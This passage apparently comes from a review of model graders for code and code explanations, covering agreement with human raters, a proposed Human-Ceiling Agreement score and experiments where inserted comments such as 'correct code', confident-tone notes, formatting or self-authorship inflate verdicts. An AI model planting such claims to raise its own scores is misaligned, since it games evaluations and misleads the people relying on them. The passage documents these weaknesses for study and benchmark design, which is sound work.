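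The first step follows *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which warns that a single overall correlation can hide important differences between a model's labels and people's. For commit messages, the six developers' overall alpha of 0.69 for Why hid weaker agreement on the low-consensus half of the messages, where alpha was only 0.40.

### The original graders fall short

The table gives alpha over all items in each dataset. The first two columns compare individual graders, and the last two compare a grader with a pooled label.

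| | Two people | Model and one person | One person and the others' median | Model and everyone's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Content adequacy, Python | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Fluency, Python | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
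| Commit messages, What | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages, Why | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The model falls short of a person in all nine rows, whether the comparison uses individual or pooled labels. Comparing the first column with the last, as Zeng and colleagues did with correlations, would put the model ahead on Why and on readability. Pooling can have a large effect. On readability, two students agreed with each other at only 0.18, but one student agreed with the median of the other eight at 0.40. The evidence that the model falls short is weakest on readability, because the confidence interval for the gap includes zero when individual labels are used.

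Only three people scored each summary, so the matched baseline is slightly too low. It compares the held-out person with the median of the other two scores, while the model is compared with the median of all three, which is more stable. So the model probably falls short on summaries by a little more than the table shows.

The shortfall on What has several possible causes. The developers could open the whole project, whereas GPT-4 saw only the change and the message. GPT-4 may also grade more harshly or more leniently than people do, which could help explain why its alpha for What is only 0.41 when its correlation was 0.65. If so, the result is a smaller problem than it appears for a benchmark that ranks models.

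The human graders and GPT-4-turbo had different instructions for scoring fluency. Under the human graders' guidelines, a summary scored 5 if anyone could follow it without specialist knowledge, and 3 if it was easy only for developers who knew the system. GPT-4-turbo's prompt had only labels from "very poor" to "very good". Yet when Crupi and colleagues added the human guidelines to the prompt, they calculated that alpha for fluency fell from 0.29 to 0.23 on Java and from 0.44 to 0.38 on Python. Among the Java summaries, GPT-4-turbo overrated fluency most for those written by programmers, by an average of 0.76 points. Perhaps it failed to identify which summaries needed specialist knowledge because it already had that knowledge.

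### Newer models and groups of agents

GPT-4 is an old model, so He and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They also tried two methods that combine several judgements. In CodeVisionary, several AI agents write separate reports and then negotiate a score. SE-Jury combines verdicts from several grading strategies. To save money, the team ran both methods with a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. The table gives alpha with the pooled label, next to the matched human baseline.

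| | One person | Original grader | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | CodeVisionary | SE-Jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Content adequacy, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.55 | −0.24 |
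| Fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Fluency, Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Commit messages, What | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Commit messages, Why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The three newer models are not consistently better than the original grader. All three beat it on What, but none does on Why or readability. Opus 4.8 is ahead in four of the nine rows, and the other two are ahead in two each.

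This result probably understates what the newer models can do. He and colleagues reused the original prompts word for word, and the earlier researchers had chosen some of those prompts to suit the old graders. Zeng and colleagues picked GPT-4 and its prompt from 32 combinations of model, prompt and scoring method because its scores were closest to people's on these same 400 messages. The newer models weren't selected this way, so some of GPT-4's lead on Why could be luck that wouldn't carry over to new messages.

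The low scores for conciseness on Java may come from strict grading. People rated nearly all the summaries as concise, with average scores from 4.45 to 4.92 out of 5 depending on who or what wrote them. Because the human scores vary so little, a grader that takes off a point for a needless detail can lose most of its agreement with people, even if the deduction is reasonable.

CodeVisionary is about level with a single human grader on conciseness, and both multi-agent methods are statistically level with one on readability. In a stricter test, where the held-out student had no influence on the pooled label, CodeVisionary was significantly ahead on readability. A method could do this without special insight, because a single student's scores were very noisy and combining several judgements can reduce a method's own noise. But CodeVisionary was nearly useless on fluency, and SE-Jury did worse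 than chance on conciseness, so a good result in one category doesn't show that a method will work in another.

### Why models seem to win on disputed items

Model graders can look far better than people on low-consensus items. Each of 23 Java summaries and 68 Python summaries received a different content adequacy score from every human rater. On these, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the matched human baseline was 0.02 and −0.02. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model finds the right score when people can't.

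The way the items were chosen can produce this result by itself. Suppose a summary deserves a 3, and each person gives it 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. If we keep only the cases where the first person gave 2 and the second gave 4, their median is 3. An equally able third person will be two-thirds of a point from that median on average, while the first two are 2 points from each other. The third person looks much better only because the selection required the other two to disagree. A model grader is in the same position as the third person, since nobody used its scores to pick the disputed items.

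To test this explanation, He and colleagues put a person in the model's place. For each summary, they used each of the three human scores in turn as the judge's, and called the summary disputed if the other two scores differed. The human judge's apparent lead over the matched baseline was 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, larger than GPT-4-turbo's leads of 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries and against the same two people.

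Six developers scored each commit message, which allows a cleaner test, and on disputed messages GPT-4 and a single developer are about equally good. GPT-4's alpha with the pooled label for Why on these messages was 0.63, against 0.40 among the developers. Most of this lead came from the unfair comparison described earlier, because a held-out developer's alpha with the others' median was 0.57. He and colleagues then used three developers to pick the disputed messages and the other three to provide the scores. Averaged over all 20 ways of splitting the six, GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.03. Compared with individual developers instead, GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead of 0.07. In a further check, where the held-out developer had no part in choosing the messages, the developer was ahead by 0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero.

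### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Separate results for every consensus group make it hard to rank graders, so He and colleagues propose a single score called Human-Ceiling Agreement, or HCA. It is 0 for a grader who scores at random and 1 for one who is as close to people as they are to each other. For each item *i*, the calculation uses three average distances in points:

- *C*ᵢ is the distance between two people's scores.
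- *D*ᵢ is the distance between the model's score and a person's.
- *R*ᵢ is the distance between a random score and a person's. The random scores follow the overall frequencies of the human scores, so if a third of those are 4s, a third of the random scores are too.

The weight of an item is *w*ᵢ = max(0, *R*ᵢ − *C*ᵢ), so items on which people agree count more, and items on which they agree no better than chance don't count at all. The score is

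HCA = Σ *w*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ − *D*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ − *C*ᵢ)

He and colleagues give an example with three items, on a scale where all five scores are equally common:

| Human scores | Model's score | *C* | *D* | *R* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | Any | 2.67 | Not needed | 1.73 | 0 |

The numerator is 2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1 = 2.67 and the denominator is 2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67 = 4.44, so HCA is 0.60. This means the model is 60% of the way from random scoring to human agreement.

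HCA can exceed 1, despite its name. On the second item, the model's score is closer to the human scores than they are to each other, only because it chose the most common score. A grader that always predicted the middle of the human scores would get more than 1 without understanding anything that people had missed.

On content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo's HCA is 0.57 for Java and 0.66 for Python, and Opus 4.8's is 0.59 and 0.57. HCA is higher for commit messages, where Opus 4.8 leads on What with 0.79 and QwQ-32B, a fairly small open model, leads on Why with 0.91. These figures mostly describe performance on easy items. For example, summaries with unanimous scores make up 51% of the Java set but carry 88% of the weight for content adequacy.

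For readability, HCA is hard to interpret because the students agreed only slightly better than chance. CodeVisionary scores 1.13 and GPT-5.4-mini on its own scores 0.99, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the agents' negotiation may have added little. Even small models from 2024 score between 0.61 and 0.79. He and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between random scoring and human agreement so that readers can spot datasets like this one.

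### Applying the baseline to questions about code

None of the three datasets contains answers to questions about code. Their graders could see the code but had no reference answer, while graders of answers to code questions usually have a reference but can't see the code. A reference might bring a model's scores closer to people's by specifying what a good answer contains, so the size of the shortfall may be different for such answers.

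The unfair comparison occurs in studies of questions about code. In the study of agentic search, the model grader's kappa of 0.74 measures agreement with the engineers' majority verdict, while the engineers' kappa of 0.81 measures agreement with each other, so the model is probably further behind a single engineer than these figures suggest. SLR-Eval avoids the problem by comparing one model verdict with one person's verdict, and it found that the model agreed with people almost as closely as they agreed with each other. This is better evidence that a model can match a person, but it concerns yes/no items about software specifications.

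### When more than one score is reasonable

All these comparisons treat human disagreement mainly as error. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies of model graders in software engineering, argues that some items have no single right score. A criterion such as readability may be too vague, or the grader may lack needed context. Two different scores can then both be reasonable, and pooling them into one label hides one of them or replaces both with a different score.

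The false answer about `load_timeout` deserves a 2 or a 5 for completeness, depending on how a grader interprets the term. If half the graders interpret it each way, their average score is 3.5, which is wrong under both interpretations. A model that gave 3.5 would match that average exactly.

*From Code to Courtroom* also questions using alpha to compare models with people. Alpha treats graders as interchangeable and was designed for human errors that vary at random, whereas a model tends to repeat its errors. The review recommends keeping every human score and comparing the distribution of the model's scores with the distribution of people's scores. One suitable measure is the earth mover's distance, which is how far the scores in one distribution would have to move to match the other. It also recommends reporting results separately for items with high and low agreement, as the later re-analysis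 does.

Matching the spread of human scores is a poor goal when people are wrong. For example, a model that matched the programmers who rated ChatGPT's answers would miss as many incorrect answers as they did. Whether `load_timeout` returns 30 is a matter of fact, so a pooled label is a more sensible standard for accuracy, and a test run of the code is better still. For completeness, rewriting the rubric so that it allows only one reading is the better remedy. The argument against pooling is strongest for judgements that no rubric can fully settle, such as whether an explanation of a design decision is convincing.

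When graders' disagreement is mostly random, averaging their scores makes the human standard considerably more reliable. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) studied coherence and three other qualities in 1,600 summaries of news articles. For coherence, the estimated reliability was 0.56 for one expert's scores and 0.79 for the average of three experts' scores. Some of this agreement may come from the experts having seen each other's earlier scores.

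The average of several people's scores can be reliable and still be the wrong standard. Five crowdworkers scored the same summaries, and the reliability of their average for coherence was even higher, at 0.83. A model grader's coherence scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.57 but with the crowdworkers' average at only 0.03. The correlation between the experts' average and the crowdworkers' was only 0.04. The crowdworkers' scores depended partly on which article a summary came from, but they showed no significant difference between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries. Adding more crowdworkers would have made their average more stable but no more useful for comparing the systems.

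## Experiments that change an answer's surface but not its substance

Comparing graders with each other can't reveal an error that they all make. Researchers can look for such errors, without any human scores, by making two versions of an answer that differ only in something irrelevant and grading both. In the earlier notation, each score is *s* = *t* + *b* + *e*. Both versions deserve the same *t*, so the difference between their scores is

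*s*₂ − *s*₁ = (*b*₂ − *b*₁) + (*e*₂ − *e*₁)

Over many answers the random errors average out, which leaves the systematic effect of the change.

Suppose we add "I have maintained Python for 20 years and have checked this" to the false answer about `load_timeout`. The answer's accuracy score should stay at 1 out of 5. If the added sentence raises the scores of such answers by half a point on average, the grader has a systematic error, even if every other grader shares it. The test detects only this error, so a grader that gave every answer a 3 would pass.

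The experiments below used programs, general questions or pairs of answers. None altered a prose answer about code and graded both versions on a scale, so applying their results to graded explanations of code is partly inference.

### Six changes to programs

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. They removed all comments, then made six versions of every program without changing what it did. In four versions, they added comments stating that an expert wrote the code, that a beginner wrote it, that it was correct, or that it did something other than its real task. In the fifth, they replaced the variable names with random strings of 24 letters. In the sixth, they added a function that the program never used.

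Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged whether each program was correct, without tests or a reference solution. The table shows the percentage of Python programs that two of them judged correct.

| Change | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, incorrect programs | Claude, correct programs | Claude, incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 36.9 | 64.2 | 19.3 |
| "Correct code" | 92.2 | 49.0 | 82.8 | 34.7 |
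| Expert author | 84.6 | 39.2 | 63.2 | 18.7 |
| Beginner author | 79.6 | 29.0 | 53.2 | 13.2 |
| Wrong description of the task | 60.5 | 17.5 | 48.7 | 14.5 |
| Random variable names | 87.3 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 31.0 |
| Unused function | 77.7 | 32.8 | 60.7 | 19.8 |

The comment "correct code" made both models pass more programs, whether or not the programs were correct. A wrong description made them pass fewer. Claims of expertise had little effect on the pass rate, but a comment supposedly written by a beginner lowered it.

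Overall accuracy hides most of this effect. Half the programs were correct. GPT-4o passed 60.8% of the unaltered programs but only 39.0% of those with a wrong description, yet its accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 71.5%, because it failed more incorrect programs as well as more correct ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, the comment "correct code" raised the pass rate from 32.8% to 62.6% and accuracy from 66.3% to 70.7%, because the model had been too strict before. Despite this gain in accuracy, a tested model that routinely labelled its own code correct would gain an unfair lead over one that didn't.

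Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across models and languages, but adding more had a consistent effect. With eight unused functions, the share of incorrect Python programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash judged correct rose from 36.5% to 53.4%. These programs were more than five times as long as before, so the cause could be length, apparent sophistication or both.

The results for claims of correctness should carry over to written explanations of code, since prose can contain such claims too and these models judged one program at a time, which is how most benchmarks for questions about code grade answers. The results for wrong descriptions carry over less well, because a false description of what the code does is a real error in an explanation and should lose marks.

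*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* includes a similar test with harmless rewrites, such as turning one kind of loop into another, of 332 correct programs that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5 had both judged correct. GPT-4-turbo rejected the rewritten version of 21% of the Java programs and 36% of the Python ones. Some of these reversals could be random, because the researchers chose programs that the models had already accepted and don't report a second verdict on the unaltered code.

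Newer models may make different errors. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review? (2026)*, twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. They rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, but all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. A flattering comment can't do much harm if a grader reliably catches faults, so the effects on GPT-4o may not carry over to such models.

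### Notes about an answer and the order of two answers

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, changed the grader's instructions instead of the code. The grader had to choose the better response in each of 5,352 pairs, which contained one good and one bad response and came from three tasks: writing code, repairing it and writing tests. In most conditions the prompt also contained one of 11 notes that described the two responses differently, for example by calling the first a refined version of the second. The researchers ran the two smaller graders with the good response first and again with it second.

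This table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, chose the good response when the task was writing code. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Note about the first response | Good response first | Good response second | Average accuracy | First response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% | 58.4% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% | 51.0% | 77.1% |
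| Refined version | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% | 85.1% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% | 92.1% |
| Long and detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% | 29.1% |

Without a note, the model favoured the first response and did little better than guessing. The notes changed which response it chose but had little effect on its average accuracy. A researcher who always put the good response first would conclude that praising its tone raised accuracy from 61% to 93%.

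The larger Qwen3-4B had the opposite position bias. With no note, it was right 67.5% of the time when the good response came first and 75.4% when it came second. It was less sensitive to the notes, but the accuracy figures cover only the 44% of cases in which it gave a usable verdict.

The notes could also change which grader looked better. When the good response came first, Qwen3-4B led Qwen2.5-Coder-3B by 67.5% to 61.0% without a note but trailed it by 71.7% to 78.1% with the handbook note. Averaged over both orders, Qwen3-4B was about 20 points ahead with or without the note. The study did not rank the models that wrote the code.

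Zhao and colleagues also report results for a GPT model, but these are unreliable. GPT's overall accuracy at writing code is exactly 12.48 points above Qwen3-4B's without a note and with each of the 11 notes. The gap is always 8.50 points for repairs and 19.03 for tests. Separate measurements of two models would not differ by the same amount, to two decimal places, in every condition of a task, so whatever the cause, these figures aren't independent evidence about GPT.

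Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) provide better evidence on larger models in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 graders on pairs of answers to general questions. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the share of choices for the answer shown first was from 50%. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Order effects are therefore small in some current models but not all.

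They also depend on how close the two answers are in quality. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models choose between news summaries of nearly equal length. When a model had to pick a winner, swapping the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of its choices, depending on the model and the layout of the prompt. The models favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of model and layout. When the article was moved to the other end of the prompt, three of the four models switched which position they favoured.

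A benchmark that grades one answer at a time has no such order effect. These percentages also can't be converted into points on a scale, because if two answers deserve almost the same score, a bias worth a tenth of a point could decide every comparison between them while barely changing either one's score.

### Length and formatting

In the study of news summaries, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons. After Zarei and colleagues held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. The drop doesn't show how much of the original preference was a mistake, since a longer summary may contain more of the important facts.

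In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested the effect of length alone. A model expanded 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts, and five graders chose between the two versions or called a tie. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each grader preferred the longer version than the shorter one. The second column gives the same figure for text with formatting, such as headings and lists, against plain prose with the same content.

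| Grader | Longer over shorter | Formatted over plain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +72 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +68 |

Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of the five graders. Headings and lists can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for them is reasonable. But two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average, while every grader except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

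Norman and colleagues report that length bias has almost disappeared. In all 21 of their graders, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. Those graders included Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models in the table, which clearly preferred padded answers in Soumik's test. Both results can be right, because Norman and colleagues used existing answers that also differed in quality. If the longer answers were sometimes worse, the correlation could hide a preference for length. Soumik's test is more direct, though it has only 50 pairs.

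This kind of bias could favour tools that answer questions about code with long, heavily formatted reports. In a scheme such as SWE-QA's, better organisation can fairly earn marks for clarity. A test would need to check whether formatting also raises the scores for accuracy and completeness, and asking only which of two answers is better can't show that.

### Convincing but false explanations

People miss errors in well-written answers, and model graders might too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges (2026)* tested this with questions about images, keeping the answers the same and varying only the explanations that came with them. Plausible explanations misled the graders, to an extent that varied with the model and the dataset. In a question about code, the explanation is usually part of what the grader marks, so a false explanation should lower the score. The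 equivalent test for code would therefore compare a clumsy false explanation with a fluent one that makes the same false claims.

A small check on written explanations of code is more encouraging. In *Solver to System (2026)*, models explained why they considered a scientific program faulty, and a model grader looked for false claims about the code in their explanations. An expert working separately agreed with the grader on 18 of 20 explanations. In the other two, the grader reported a false claim where the expert found none. However, the grader could see the code, unlike most graders of answers to questions about code.

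### Answers from the grader's own family

A grader may be more lenient towards answers that it wrote itself or that a related model wrote. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this with yes/no items that a computer could check. For programming problems, each item was a test, and the grader had to judge whether a program would pass it. Their measure is

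ratio = (share of failed items the grader wrongly passes in its own answers) / (the same share in unrelated models' answers)

A ratio of 1 means no special leniency. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its errors were rare but heavily concentrated in its grading of its own programs. A strong model's mistakes might be harder to spot, so the researchers also split the programs into four groups by how hard they were to judge and compared programs within each group. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the groups, but it was 0 in the easiest.

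This could happen without the model recognising its own work and favouring it. A model that misunderstands a problem will probably write a faulty program and then judge it by the same misunderstanding. In the `load_timeout` example, a model that wrongly treats 0 as true in Python would give the false answer and, when grading without a reference answer, would mark it correct. A good reference answer should help with this kind of error. In StackRepoQA, where graders had one, neither model scored its own answers above the other's.

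On medical questions with more subjective items, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than expected from its general leniency. Pombal and colleagues found that items about communication were more prone to this bias than items about accuracy. Clarity scores for answers about code may likewise be more prone to it than accuracy scores.

An earlier result about human-written code is weaker than it looks. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* reports that model graders underrate programs written by people and overrate those written by models. The researchers measured this by subtracting the share of programs that passed the tests from the share a grader passed. They had kept only human programs that passed the tests, so the difference for human programs could never be above zero, and any grading mistake made it negative. Many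 of the models' programs failed the tests, and graders could wrongly pass them. A fair comparison would use only programs that pass the tests.

### What the usual remedies can correct

**Hiding the author's name** removes the effect of the name itself. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first response 64% of the time, instead of 58%, when a note said it came from a well-known model. But Pombal and colleagues found that models favored their own answers even though the prompts didn't identify the author. Hiding names also doesn't remove claims of expertise or correctness within the answer.

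**Shuffling the order** of the answers balances out a preference for one position across many comparisons, but single verdicts can still be wrong. It also can't remove a preference for length or tone, because these stay with the answer wherever it appears. A stricter method is to show each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Soumik found that this lowered the accuracy of all five graders by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points on a set of pairs in which one answer was always clearly better, because it turned some correct verdicts into ties. Ties are more useful when the answers are close in quality. For the news summaries, disagreements between the two orders fell by 44% to 65% when graders were allowed to answer "equal" and had to reason about each criterion before giving a verdict.

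Using a grader from a different model family than any of the tested models avoids the direct conflict of interest in a model marking its own answers. It doesn't remove biases that many families share, such as the preference for formatted text, which appeared in models from Google, Anthropic and Meta.

**Averaging several graders** reduces the errors that differ between them. If every pair of graders has errors that correlate at ρ, then *k* graders are worth

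*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)* found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models on a text-classification task, so the panel was worth only 2.2 independent graders. Even an unlimited number of graders with that correlation would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on about 5% of items, which no vote among them could correct. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence (2026)*, ten models were worth about 3.5, and using different families or styles of prompt didn't eliminate the shared errors. A mixed panel does help with own-answer bias. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced it in the study by Pombal and colleagues but did not remove it, partly because a model in the panel still votes on its own answers.

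**Repeated runs** remove only random variation within one grader. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both scored above 0.95 for repeatability in the tests by Norman and colleagues, but had the two strongest order effects of the 21 models. A bias can also make a grader more repeatable. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict twice on 59% of the code-writing pairs without a note and on 86% with the note about a confident tone, although its accuracy with the note was still close to 50%.

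**Access to the repository** lets a grader check claims that the reference answer omits or gets wrong, which none of the other remedies can do. It is less likely to stop irrelevant features from affecting the score, because the models tested by Moon and colleagues could read every line of each program and one added comment still changed many verdicts. Missing context also explains only some mistakes. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* attributes 32% of the wrongly passed programs it examined to missing context, but graders did no better overall on functions that needed no outside code.

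A grader that reads a repository also reads its comments, some of which may be out of date or wrong. Running the code would be a stronger check than reading it, at least for claims about what the code does. Moon and colleagues tried a weaker version in which Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote test cases before giving its verdict. For incorrect Python programs, this reduced the average effect of the six changes from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.
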